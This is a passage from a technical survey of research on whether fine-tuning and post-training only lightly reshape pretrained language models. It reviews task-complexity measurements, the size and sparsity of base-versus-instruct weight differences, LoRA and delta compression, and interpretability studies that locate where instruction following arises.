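The researchers also used GPT-4o to sort Llama 3 models' wrong answers by type of error. Formatting errors were mostly gone after 100 training examples, as the hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling up to the full training set, which had 7,500 examples for school maths.

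Another of their experiments casts doubt on judges' preferences, the kind of evidence LIMA used. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B once on LIMA's data and once on 1,000 school maths problems. The LIMA-trained model solved 14.7% of GSM8K problems, and the maths-trained model solved 46.5%. But GPT-4o, given LIMA's judging prompt, preferred the LIMA-trained model's answers 84% of the time. A judge can evidently prefer an answer for its chatty style even when it is wrong.

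Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. Their curves refute the claim that a handful of examples brings a model to its best performance. They are weaker evidence that fine-tuning taught the models to reason, because the models may instead have learned to apply reasoning they already had, as the team acknowledges. Better base models also performed better at every amount of fine-tuning data.

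Fine-tuning a model at different points in its pretraining is one way to separate the effects of the two stages. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints (versions saved during pretraining) of the 1-billion-weight OLMo. They tested each checkpoint before and after fine-tuning, with four examples in the prompt.

The tasks fell into two groups. Fine-tuning added nothing at any checkpoint on tasks where the base model improved during pretraining, such as choosing a continuation in HellaSwag. It helped a great deal on tasks where the base model never improved, such as the entailment dataset MNLI. Fine-tuning therefore helped most where the base model had shown no ability, which seems like evidence that fine-tuning teaches new skills.

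But later checkpoints did better on MNLI after fine-tuning than earlier ones, even though their scores before it were the same. Pretraining had been improving something useful for the task that did not appear in the untuned model's scores. The result supports both sides, because fine-tuning was necessary and how well it worked depended on pretraining.

Sun and Dredze found a similar pattern when they varied the prompt format. After fine-tuning, early checkpoints did well only if the test prompts had the same format as the training data. Late checkpoints did equally well with instructions they had not been trained on, so this flexibility apparently came from pretraining. With limited resources, they studied checkpoints of only one small model, and a larger base model might be able to do MNLI from examples alone.

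### How long a program the model needs

By 2026, people on both sides were using "knowledge", "capability" and "superficial" without agreed definitions. In February, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* proposed measuring the information that a base model still needs in order to do a task. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, the team defined:

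C(T, δ | θ) = length in bits of the shortest program that can use θ and scores at least δ on T

The hypothesis then becomes the claim that, for many difficult tasks, a short program is enough once it can use a pretrained model. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, but any program that reaches the score gives an upper limit. The team built programs in three ways:

- A program can contain a prompt and put it before every question.
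- It can contain training examples and fine-tune the model on them before answering.
- It can contain an adapter, a small set of extra weights to add to the model.

Before measuring the size of prompts and training examples, the team compressed them with the model itself. A token's compressed size in bits is roughly its pretraining loss, calculated using a base-2 logarithm, so a token with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten bits. Text to which the model already assigns high probability adds almost nothing to the program's size, and standard software libraries don't count toward it.

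On GSM8K, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% without help. A 4,358-bit program (about 545 bytes) brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%, and most of those bytes were the Python script rather than information about mathematics. A 151-kilobyte program raised the score to 78.4%, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. A 499-byte program raised Olmo 3 7B from 22.6 to 34.4 BLEU on translation into French. These runs started from versions saved before mid-training, so instructions added at that stage cannot explain the results.

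The result was less favourable for SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights. It reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes, which is roughly the size of the model and therefore large enough to contain a complete new set of weights.

The team then compared models before pretraining, when their weights were random, after pretraining, and after all later training. With random weights, no program got Olmo 3 7B above 1.1% on GSM8K, while after pretraining the best program reached 67.6%. Later training raised SmolLM3's best score from 58.4% to 82.8%, and after it, making the program larger than about a kilobyte made little difference. Both models' later training had included data for the tests, which probably explains part of these effects.

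### Disagreements about facts and about words

Because the definition includes the target score, LIMA's results no longer conflict with those of Raghavendra and colleagues. A little information can produce most of the gain in score, while the last few points take far more. The definition also lets prompts, small training sets and adapters be compared by program length. The best short programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones used training examples, and the longest used adapters.

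It is still unclear whether later training creates abilities or only makes them easier to reach. SmolLM3's higher best score suggests that later training added something, but the measured program lengths are only upper limits, so someone might still find a short program that gets the same score from the base model. The team also could not measure how long a program would have to be without a pretrained model, so they could not calculate how much information about a task a model contains.

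The task-complexity team deliberately set no limit on how short a program must be to count as superficial, since that is a matter of definition. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) uses the word differently, for only what a base model gains from retraining its output layer. By that standard, safe and non-toxic responses are superficial, but a gap remains on school maths and TruthfulQA. The task-complexity team replies that retraining the output layer gives programs that are neither short nor accurate. Both measurements can be right, since one concerns where the model is changed and the other how much information the change takes.

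*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) makes the strongest claim, that later training can never bring out a capability the model did not acquire in pretraining. Its evidence is a model that learned to reason at length from 1,000 examples. The claim is true by definition if any capability that later training brings out counts as acquired in pretraining. Otherwise, it needs more evidence than one case in which a small amount of training was enough.

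*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, November 2026) shows why these meanings need to be kept separate. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal vectors distinguished the texts well, but the models did not when they answered directly, and post-training made their answers worse on average. When the models were asked whether negated statements were true, post-training corrected answers that several base models had got wrong.

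Laubrock considers this largely consistent with the superficial alignment hypothesis with respect to the internal representation of the text. But in the two models with a checkpoint after each stage, the judgments of authorship changed during supervised fine-tuning, and the weights responsible were in the early layers. Fine-tuning can therefore alter a model's computation from an early stage while leaving most of its representations intact.

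## Since 2023: Measuring how far the weights move

When a developer publishes both a base model and its instruct version, anyone can subtract one set of weights from the other. Researchers have done this with many open models to test whether the difference is small or confined to a small part of the model, as one might expect if later training is superficial. The difference is usually small compared with the weights themselves, but nearly all of the weights change, and the size of the difference is a poor guide to what the model has learned.

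### Three measures on two weights

Suppose a model has only two weights, which are (3, 4) before fine-tuning and (3.4, 3.7) after it.

The *weight difference* is the new weights minus the old ones, entry by entry: (0.4, −0.3).

The *relative weight change* is the size of this difference divided by the size of the base weights. Size is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which for a matrix is the Frobenius norm. The difference has size √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5 and the base weights have size √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the relative change is 10%.

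*Cosine similarity* measures how closely the old and new weights point in the same direction. To get it, multiply the matching entries, add up the products and divide by both sizes:

(3 × 3.4 + 4 × 3.7) / (5 × 5.025) = 0.995

Weights of (3.3, 4.4) would also be 10% away from the base, but their cosine similarity would be exactly 1, because both weights grew by the same proportion. So it helps to have both numbers.

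A cosine close to 1 can make a change look smaller than it is. If the overall size of the weights stays about the same, a relative change of ε gives a cosine of about 1 − ε²/2. A cosine of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a change of about 14%.

### Eight base models and their instruct versions

*Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (Wang, 2026) compares eight open base models with their instruct versions. The table gives the average relative change per layer and the range of cosines across layers.

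| Model | Mean relative change | Cosine similarity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.6% | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.1% | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.5% | above 0.999 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.5% | above 0.999 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.5% | 0.998 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 4.9% | 0.998–0.999 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.0% | 0.991–0.995 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.6% | 0.990–0.995 |

A model's weights consist of a few hundred tensors, each a matrix or a list of numbers. All 291 tensors in Llama-3.1-8B differed between the base and instruction-tuned versions. In Qwen2.5-7B, 337 of 339 differed, and the other two were short lists of biases.

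The percentages are rough, since a second table in the same paper gives 1.6% for Mistral and 12.2% for Llama-3.2-1B, apparently for the same quantity. The order of the models with the smallest changes is therefore uncertain, but Llama-3.2-1B changed far more than they did in both tables. Altaf's *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) independently supports the cosines, with values of 0.99 or more for all seven base–instruct pairs it covers, including two from the newer Qwen3 series.

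Continued pretraining moves the weights much further. Alibaba made its Qwen2.5-Coder and Qwen2.5-Math models by training Qwen2.5 base models on large amounts of code or mathematics. Wang compared four of them with their base models and found average cosine similarities between 0.53 and 0.75. Altaf got 0.20 to 0.60 for three such models, counting only the attention and feed-forward matrices.

The relative changes in Wang's table for these four models range from 31% to 83%, but three of them look too small. Two vectors with a cosine of 0.70 must differ by at least 71% of the base vector's length, but the table lists a change of 36% alongside that cosine. The cosines are probably more reliable.

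#### What the instruct models had been through

Released instruct models have often had reinforcement learning or preference training as well as instruction fine-tuning, so the distance between their weights and the base model's measures the combined effect of these stages.

Wang suggests that the Llama 3.2 models moved so far because of heavier reinforcement learning, and that Mistral moved so little because its later training was mostly supervised. The eight pairs cannot test this because, as Wang acknowledges, they also differ in architecture, size and data. The distance can vary widely even within one family. Mistral's 7-billion-weight instruct model moved 14.0% from its base in version 0.1 and 0.6% in version 0.3, eight months later. The figure for Google's 2-billion-weight Gemma fell from 61% in its first generation to 4.9% in its second, while the figure for Meta's models of 7 to 8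 billion weights barely changed, from 5.2% for Llama 2 to 4.5% for Llama 3.1.

A better test is to measure one model after each stage of its training, or to fine-tune one base model under controlled conditions. Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) did both in *Who Built This Model?* while looking for ways to identify which base model a model came from.

### One base model, four amounts of data

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on 10, 25, 50 and 100% of the Alpaca data, with each smaller set contained in the larger ones. Three existing similarity scores and a new one of the team's hardly registered the training, and all four stayed at 0.998 or above. Another of the team's scores, subspace alignment, fell as the data grew:

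| Alpaca examples | Subspace alignment with the base model |
| --- | --- |
| 5,200 | 0.976 |
| 13,000 | 0.935 |
| 26,000 | 0.903 |
| 52,000 | 0.889 |

A weight matrix amplifies some directions in its output more than others. For each matrix, the team compared the space spanned by the 256 strongest directions before training with the corresponding space after training. A score of 1 means the two spaces are identical.

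The score measures the worst cases by design, averaging the three least aligned of 256 directions in the three least aligned layers for each type of matrix. An alignment of 0.889 therefore doesn't mean that 11% of the model has changed. When the team averaged 20 directions instead of three, the score for the full dataset was 0.979.

The larger sets also got more training, because each run made three passes over its examples in batches of 128. The smallest set got about 120 updates and the largest about 1,200. The decline could come from the extra examples, the extra updates or both. Training on the smallest set, with 5,200 examples, for 1,200 updates would help separate the two effects.

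The last drop in the table, from 0.903 to 0.889, may not mean anything. When the team added a little random noise to the weights and measured again, the score for the full dataset fell from 0.889 to 0.872, a slightly larger drop.

Tülu 3 also started from Llama-3.1-8B, and Ai2 released a version after each training stage. By the same score, its alignment with the base model was 0.783 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.783 after training on preferences and 0.787 after reinforcement learning, so nearly all of the measured change happened in the supervised stage. This is some evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't explain the larger distances in Wang's table, but it comes from only one model, and a worst-case score can miss small changes elsewhere.

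### How many weights change at all

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, counted the weights that stayed the same in each training stage. They compared public checkpoints from before and after supervised fine-tuning for the 8- and 70-billion-weight versions of Tülu 3 and for Eurus-2, a 7-billion-weight reasoning model. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% of the weights unchanged.

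They did the same for the reinforcement learning stage of ten models and found that 68.5 to 96% of the weights were unchanged. They counted preference methods such as DPO (direct preference optimization) as reinforcement learning. DPO trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without the separate reward model that OpenAI used for InstructGPT.

The contrast seems to depend more on the training text than on the training method. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own answers, after removing the wrong ones by rejection sampling. Although this was supervised fine-tuning with the ordinary loss, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. But DPO on responses unlike the model's own left only about 7% unchanged.

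| Training | Text close to the model's own output? | Weights unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supervised, on its own correct answers | Yes | 91.2% |
| Supervised, Tülu 3 8B | No | 6.8% |
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | Yes | 81.4% |
| DPO, Zephyr 7B | No | 7.7% |

The team's explanation is that a model needs little change to produce text to which it already assigns high probability. This fits the gradient of the loss, which shrinks as the target token becomes more probable. However, optimisers such as Adam largely cancel out the overall scale of the gradients, so smaller gradients do not guarantee smaller steps. The rows of the table also come from models trained with different recipes, and most are public checkpoints rather than controlled runs.

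### The changes that rounding hides

In these counts, a weight was "unchanged" if its stored values before and after training differed by no more than 0.00001. Many of the weights counted as unchanged had moved slightly. With a limit of 0.00000001, the share of unchanged weights fell from 96.0% to 71.8% in one preference-trained model and from 80.8% to 52.5% in a model trained with reinforcement learning.

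The number format also hides small changes. Most developers release weights in bfloat16, or bf16, which uses 16 bits per number and keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits. The next bf16 number after 1 is about 1.0078, so a weight that grows from 1 to 1.003 is still stored as 1. In general, rounding erases any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight.

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) show in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a single reinforcement learning step is usually too small to change a weight's bf16 value. At a typical learning rate of 0.000003, Adam usually changes a weight by about that amount or less per step. A weight of 0.02 has to move by roughly 0.00008 before its bf16 value changes, which would take about 26 such steps in the same direction. In their runs, about 99% of the weights received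 a gradient at every step, but about 99% of the bf16 values stayed the same from one step to the next.

Training programs commonly keep a second copy of the weights in 32 bits, where small changes can add up until they are large enough to change the bf16 copy. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) compared the two copies during reinforcement learning on a model with 30 billion weights. Over 99.4% of the 32-bit weights changed between measurements, but less than 1% of the bf16 weights did.

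If the program keeps only a bf16 copy, the small changes are permanently lost. Altaf ran into this problem with ordinary fine-tuning of small models. In a first round of runs with bf16 weights, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed, compared with at most 0.001% when the weights were 32-bit. So the changes from supervised fine-tuning can look as sparse as those from reinforcement learning if the weights are stored at low enough precision.

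Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, made the most direct test of the idea that reinforcement learning trains a small subnetwork and leaves the rest of the model alone. When they repeated their reinforcement learning with 32-bit numbers, nearly every weight changed and the model performed equally well, which is hard to reconcile with that idea.

In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept that rounding exaggerates the effect but argue that it doesn't fully explain it. They recounted the unchanged weights with a method designed for bf16 and found that 0.6 to 18.8% were unchanged after supervised fine-tuning, compared with 36 to 92% after reinforcement learning. They also compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods. In one middle layer, about 58% of the weights that changed in either of two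 runs changed in both, while about 43% would be expected by chance.

So something about the pretrained model influences where the visible changes occur. But Zhu and colleagues found that most of the sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate. The share of unchanged weights depends heavily on how large the steps are compared with the rounding. Reinforcement learning generally uses smaller steps than supervised fine-tuning, because larger ones make it unstable. The safest conclusion from these counts is that both methods move nearly all the weights, and that supervised fine-tuning usually moves them further.

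### LoRA: fine-tuning with far fewer numbers

A dense update is expensive to store. Each fine-tuned copy of GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, as much as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, avoided this by leaving the pretrained weights fixed and training a compact form of the weight difference. For a pretrained matrix W₀, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) uses:

W = W₀ + BA

W₀ has *d* rows and *k* columns, B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns, where *r* is small, often below 10. The product BA has the same dimensions as W₀, but its rank is at most *r* because every row is a weighted sum of the *r* rows of A. For example, with *r* = 1, if B is a column with entries 1 and 2 and A is the row (3, 4), then BA has the rows (3, 4) and (6, 8).

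Training starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B, so BA is zero and the model initially behaves like the pretrained one. Gradient descent then updates only A and B. Afterwards, the developer can add BA to W₀ and store the sum, so the finished model runs as fast as the pretrained one.

In GPT-3, the matrix that produces the queries has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, or about 151 million entries. With *r* = 4, B and A together have:

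12,288 × 4 + 4 × 12,288 = 98,304 entries

For each weight matrix it adapts in GPT-3, LoRA trains less than a thousandth as many weights as full fine-tuning. Applying it to the query and value matrices in all 96 layers gives about 18.9 million trainable weights, or 0.01% of the model. The file for each task shrank from 350 gigabytes to about 35 megabytes. Training memory fell from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, mostly because Adam no longer had to keep running averages for the fixed weights.

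The team's test results were about as good as with full fine-tuning. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the 1.5-billion-weight model DeBERTa averaged 91.3 with 4.7 million trainable weights and 91.1 with full fine-tuning.

#### What LoRA shows about ordinary fine-tuning

Hu and colleagues had proposed LoRA because they suspected that the change needed to adapt a model has a low "intrinsic rank". LoRA's success shows that a low-rank change can be enough for the tasks they tested, but ordinary fine-tuning, which doesn't restrict the rank, may still produce a change of higher rank.

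Fine-tuning does not produce low-rank weight updates in the strict sense. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank updates with every training method they tried. But a few directions can dominate even a full-rank matrix, so the rank alone is not very informative.

Altaf studied this more closely by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B on 10,000 examples from a cleaned version of Alpaca. Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces, which can be sorted from strongest to weakest. The table compares the pieces of the average update with those of a random matrix. "Energy" is the sum of the squared entries.

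| Measure | Fine-tuning update | Random matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pieces at least 1% as strong as the strongest | 97.3% | 99.6% |
| Pieces needed for 90% of the energy | 54.1% | 71.6% |
| Energy in the strongest piece | 4.2% | 0.6% |

The fine-tuning update has a few strong directions and many weak ones. This is why it looks almost like random noise in the first row but shows a clear structure in the last, with about seven times as much energy in the strongest piece.

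The tail matters when turning a finished model into a LoRA. Wang tried to approximate the weight differences of three Qwen2.5 models to within 5%, using only the strongest pieces of each difference. At that accuracy, the LoRA matrices B and A would have taken up more space than the full matrices in 87 of the 88 layers. A 5% limit is strict, though, and a model built from a much rougher approximation might answer equally well.

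An update concentrated in a few strong directions is not evidence that a model has learned to follow instructions, or learned anything else useful. Altaf tested this by fine-tuning the same model on other text, with similar settings and the same number of tokens. The strongest direction accounted for 4.0% of the energy after training on Wikipedia articles and 3.8% after training on Python code. When the words in the Wikipedia articles were put in random order, it accounted for 9.0%, more than for any other data.

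Altaf also answers an argument related to the superficial alignment hypothesis. Wu and colleagues had measured the effective rank of whole weight matrices, a count of a matrix's directions in which weak ones count for less, before and after later training. It hardly changed, which they took as a sign that the training had been superficial. Altaf found that adding a random matrix of the same size as the update also left the effective rank almost the same, but reduced one model's accuracy on GSM8K from 60% to 5%. Whether a change of a given size improves or ruins a model therefore depends on the direction of the change.

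### Removing, compressing and transplanting the difference

Removing a weight difference is one way to find out what it does. Wang did this to save memory when a computer runs several versions of a model at once. Wang replaced all 32 layers of the instruct version of Mistral-7B-v0.3 with the base model's layers, keeping only parts such as the embeddings and the output matrix from the instruct model.

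The MMLU score barely changed, from 61.1% to 61.5%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the score fell from 59.3% to 51.7%. In a small test with 12 prompts, the answers were still coherent and correct, but the model went back to continuing the text instead of following the instruction. The average change of 0.6% in the layers therefore made little difference to most of the multiple-choice scores, but without it the model didn't behave like an assistant.

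Across Wang's eight pairs, larger weight changes tended to go with larger gains on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.82. The three models whose weights changed most gained 5 to 9 percentage points over their base versions. But there were only eight pairs, and they differed in many other ways, so the correlation may reflect the developers' training recipes more than the size of the weight changes.

#### One bit per weight

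Because the weight difference is small, storing it crudely changes the final weights only slightly. The crudest useful method keeps only the sign of each entry and one multiplier for the whole matrix. In the two-weight example, the difference was (0.4, −0.3). The multiplier is the average absolute value of the entries, 0.35, so the compressed difference is (0.35, −0.35) and the restored weights are (3.35, 3.65) instead of (3.4, 3.7).

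If the entries of a real weight difference followed a bell curve, this would leave an error of about 60% of the difference. For Llama-3.1-8B, whose weights moved by 4.5%, that would be only 2.7% of the weights. Unlike cutting off the weak rank-1 pieces, this method also preserves whether each weight increased or decreased.

BitDelta, a method from 2024, stores weight differences in this way and then adjusts the multipliers with a little extra training. Its developers reported little loss of quality on fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. For a model with 8 billion weights, a full copy in bf16 takes 16 gigabytes, while storing the differences at one bit per weight takes 1 gigabyte. A company could keep one base model in memory and add a small file for each fine-tuned version.

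DeltaZip also compresses weight differences. In Wang's comparison, it saved 83% of the memory for Qwen2.5-3B and 85% for Llama-3.2-1B. This was more than sharing whole layers saved, but DeltaZip added several seconds of processing.

A gigabyte is still far more than the few hundred bytes of program that brought out much of a base model's ability on some tasks. Both sizes are only upper limits on how much information the new behaviour requires.

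#### Adding the difference to another model

Weight differences can also be added to other models, a technique known as task arithmetic. For instruction following, the formula is:

new weights = specialised model + (instruct model − base model)

The specialised model must come from the same base model. A Taiwanese team used this method in 2023 and called the difference a chat vector. They added the difference between the weights of Llama 2 Chat and Llama 2 to a version of Llama 2 that had gone through continued pretraining on Traditional Chinese. The resulting model could follow instructions in Chinese without any instruction fine-tuning. The chat vector also contained the effects of Llama 2 Chat's reinforcement learning.

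Adding a weight difference to another model makes sense only if each position in the matrices still has the same role in both models. To show how easily this can fail, Wang reordered the internal units of one feed-forward part in Qwen2.5-1.5B, moving the rows and columns of its matrices together. The output stayed the same apart from rounding, but the weights' cosine similarity with the instruct version fell from about 1 to 0.002. Adding a weight difference to the reordered model would therefore change the wrong weights.

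Even a developer's own base and fine-tuned releases may not match. Altaf found a cosine similarity of 0.00 between Ai2's main release of the OLMo 2 1B base model and the supervised version supposedly trained from it. A checkpoint from another branch of the same release gave 0.995 and was evidently much closer to the real starting point. Subtracting the main release from the supervised version would have produced a weight difference unrelated to the fine-tuning, but it would still have looked like a normal update by some of Altaf's rank measures.

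## Since 2023: What the changed weights do inside the model

The size of a weight difference does not show which of its many small changes make a model follow instructions, so researchers run a base model and its tuned version on the same text and compare what happens inside. They have mostly found that tuning adjusts parts that had already formed during pretraining. The evidence is stronger when a method tests whether a difference between the models affects the output than when it only shows that the difference exists.

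### Attribution, activations and patching

Input attribution estimates how much each word of a prompt contributed to each word of the response. Suppose a model has to translate "dog" into French and gives "chien" a probability of 0.70. Without the word "French" in the prompt, the probability falls to 0.10, so the importance of "French" for this output is 0.60.

Leaving out each word in turn takes one run per word. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes a method that takes less compute. It computes the gradient of the output with respect to each input token's vector and multiplies it by that vector. One backward pass then gives approximate scores for all the words.

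Researchers can also compare the two models' activations on the same text. This shows where the models differ, but some of the differences may not affect what the models write.

Patching tests for an effect directly. The researcher copies one part of the tuned model into the base model and checks whether the base model behaves more like the tuned one. If the base model scores 0.2 on some measure, the tuned model 0.8 and the patched model 0.5, copying that part has closed half the gap.

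Copying activations from the tuned model into the base model, unlike copying weights, can point to a part that fine-tuning never changed. Suppose a model multiplies its input by one weight and then multiplies the result by another. Both weights are 1 in the base model, and fine-tuning changes only the first, to 3. For an input of 2, the base model outputs 2 and the tuned model outputs 6. Copying the first weight into the base model raises its output to 6, and copying the second changes nothing. But copying the result of the second step also raises the output to 6, because that result already includes the effect of the first weight.

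### How tuned models use the instruction

In *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023) used attribution to compare the 7-billion-weight LLaMA with Vicuna, a version of it fine-tuned on conversations with ChatGPT. They repeated some measurements on Mistral 7B and its first instruct version. Neither tuned model was trained with reinforcement learning, so these results concern only supervised fine-tuning.

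One prompt asked for the tone of an email. Both models began by repeating the email, but only Vicuna went on to analyse its tone. The instruction's words influenced Vicuna's response throughout, while the email's words mattered mainly where Vicuna was copying them.

To measure this over many prompts, the team gave instruction words an "importance density", which is higher when a word influences many response words. Before a final rescaling, a word that strongly affects a single response word scores 1, and a word that affects 16 response words equally scores 8. People also marked whether each of Vicuna's responses followed the instruction.

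| Prompts from | LLaMA | Vicuna | Vicuna, instruction not followed | Vicuna, instruction followed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 0.89 | 1.23 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.62 |
| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 0.93 | 1.46 |

Vicuna scored higher than LLaMA on all three sets. But when Vicuna failed to follow the instruction, it scored about the same as LLaMA or lower. The gap between the models might therefore mean only that Vicuna follows instructions more often. Wu and colleagues scored each model on its own responses. Scoring both on the same response would have helped to separate how a model uses the prompt from what it writes. The result is a correlation and does not show that giving more weight to the instruction makes a model obey it.

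The team then looked at the weights. The attention part of each layer consists of many heads, parallel calculations with their own query matrices. The team used each head's matrices to work out which pairs of words the head tends to connect. For 45 verbs common in instructions, such as "write" and "classify", they took the heads that connected the verb to a different number of words after tuning and calculated the share that connected it to more.

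In the first 8 of LLaMA's 32 layers, this share was 66% for instruction verbs and 50% for common verbs in general. In Mistral the figures were 69% and 53%. None of the differences in later layers was statistically significant. The method is also less reliable there, because it applies each head's matrices to the words' initial vectors, which earlier layers would already have changed.

For the feed-forward layers, Wu and colleagues extracted the 300 strongest directions in each layer's weights, listed the words closest to each direction, and had ChatGPT describe and classify the lists. After fine-tuning, the share of directions that ChatGPT considered useful for writing rose from 51.5% to 53.5%, and the share for coding rose from 28.6% to 29.5%. The share for translation fell from 26.3% to 25.3%. The team took this as a sign that the model had forgotten some of what it knew about other languages,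 but a one-point shift in ChatGPT's labels is weak evidence for that.

### Which layers change

In *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) compared base and tuned versions of Mistral 7B and four sizes of OLMo 2, from 1 to 32 billion weights, layer by layer. They chose tuned versions that had gone through supervised fine-tuning only.

They scored how similarly the two models arrange the same texts relative to one another, with 1 meaning identical arrangements. In the largest model, the score stayed above 0.98 for the first 56 of 64 layers and fell to about 0.94 in the last. The average activation also shifted by more than 12 units in the final layers, compared with less than 1 in most earlier layers. Part of that difference may reflect scale, because activations become much larger near the end of both models.

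The weights followed a similar pattern. The team fine-tuned the models on a separate dataset and measured how much the attention matrices changed. In the 13-billion-weight model, the change was about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last. The team did not measure the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a layer's weights.

These measurements are correlational, so the team also swapped blocks of layers between the base and tuned models. Swapping the first or last fifth of the 13-billion-weight model's layers lowered its MMLU score by 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points, and swapping middle layers raised it by 0.3. The team reports the same overall pattern across datasets and models, but effects this small are weak evidence of where instruction following comes from. MMLU is also a poor test of instruction following because its multiple-choice questions mainly measure knowledge.

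### Copying weights into the base model

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested instruction following more directly, using six kinds of instruction from IFEval, such as writing entirely in capital letters or avoiding commas. Their main experiments compared the base and instruct versions of three Llama models with 3 to 13 billion weights. The instruct versions had further training after instruction fine-tuning, so the results cannot isolate its effect.

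The method has four steps:

1. Run the instruct model on prompts with and without the instruction. The average difference between its activations gives a direction that represents the instruction.
2. For each model, measure how closely its activations match this direction when the prompt contains the instruction. The instruct model matches it better than the base model does.
3. Copy the weights of one component from the instruct model into the base model. A component is either an attention head or a neuron, which here means one entry in the feed-forward part's longer vector, with the weights that produce it and pass it on.
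4. Measure how much of the gap between the two models this closes.

The team first checked that the direction affects the model's behavior. When they added it to the base model's activations, the model followed the instruction more often, especially in the middle and later layers.

On the capital-letters task, copying activations pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while copying weights pointed to neurons in the early layers. To see what each group does, the team removed components from the instruct model or restored them in the base model. Removing a few of the middle heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model helped only a little. The early neurons mattered in both tests, and neurons in later layers also had strong effects in both.

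Sun and colleagues conclude that neurons in early layers carry the signal that an instruction is present, attention heads in middle layers collect it and pass it on, and neurons in later layers turn it into output. The important heads in the instruct model also attend much more to the instruction than the same heads in the base model. This agrees with what Wu and colleagues found in Vicuna, and Sun and colleagues add causal evidence that the heads are needed.

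The same division of work appeared on all six tasks, but the neurons involved differed. When the team restored the 2,000 early neurons that mattered most for one task, the base model usually improved more on that task than on the others. Tuning therefore doesn't seem to create a single mechanism for following instructions.

The choice of tasks limits how widely these findings apply. The team used only six of IFEval's tasks because the directions they found for the others were too weak. All six concern the form of a response, which a program can check, and the model may handle requests for advice or explanation differently.

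### Why the largest changes need not matter most

Sun and colleagues also measured how much the weights changed. On average, the feed-forward weights changed more than the attention weights, particularly in the matrices that control how strongly each neuron activates. This fits the patching results, but the team points out that size alone is not a causal test.

Their own shortcut for finding important components shows why. Testing every neuron of the 13-billion-weight model exactly takes about 20 days on three graphics processors. The shortcut takes 28 seconds and estimates a component's effect by adding up, over its weights:

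weight change × gradient of the score with respect to that weight

If one weight moves by 0.1 and its gradient is 0.01, the estimated effect is 0.001. If another moves by only 0.01 but has a gradient of 2, the effect is 0.02, which is 20 times as large. (The shortcut is rough, and for this model its top 1,000 neurons included only about half of those from the exact test.)

Where a difference appears can mislead in the same way as its size. The studies used different measurements and pointed to different parts of the model:

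| Measurement | Where it pointed | Causal test? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Verbs that attention heads connect (Wu and colleagues) | First 8 layers | No |
| Similarity of activations (Zhao and colleagues) | Final layers | No |
| Size of attention weight changes (Zhao and colleagues) | Final layers | No |
| Size of all weight changes (Sun and colleagues) | Feed-forward parts | No |
| Copying activations (Sun and colleagues) | Middle attention heads | Yes |
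| Copying weights (Sun and colleagues) | Early neurons | Yes |

The early and late results are compatible, because a small change near the start can affect every later layer. The final layers convert the result into token probabilities, so their activations must differ if the two models write different text. Zhao and colleagues found that this conversion happens late when they tried to predict the next token directly from intermediate activations. In the 32-billion-weight model, accuracy was below 5% for the first 50 layers and passed 60% on MMLU in the last 14.

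They also found evidence that the final layers are not the best place to train. They divided the models into five blocks of layers and used LoRA to train selected blocks on school maths problems. In the 7-billion-weight model, training only the second block gave 37.5% accuracy, compared with 28% for training all five. In the 1-billion-weight model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all five.

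Zhao and colleagues conclude that effective alignment takes place in the network's middle layers. That goes beyond the evidence, because the experiment tested where to train for maths problems, not where ordinary fine-tuning stores instruction following. The best block also varied between models. The 32-billion-weight model's best score was only 32%, lower than the 7-billion-weight model's, so the training probably did not work well in general.

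The findings about attention may still conflict. Wu and colleagues emphasise early attention heads, whereas Sun and colleagues trace the signal to early feed-forward neurons. However, Sun and colleagues copied only two of the four matrices in each head, because several heads can share the other two. Their test may therefore miss some changes in attention.

### Whether tuning rebuilds circuits

A circuit is a group of components that together do a particular job. If tuning built new circuits, the base and instruct models should rely on different attention heads.

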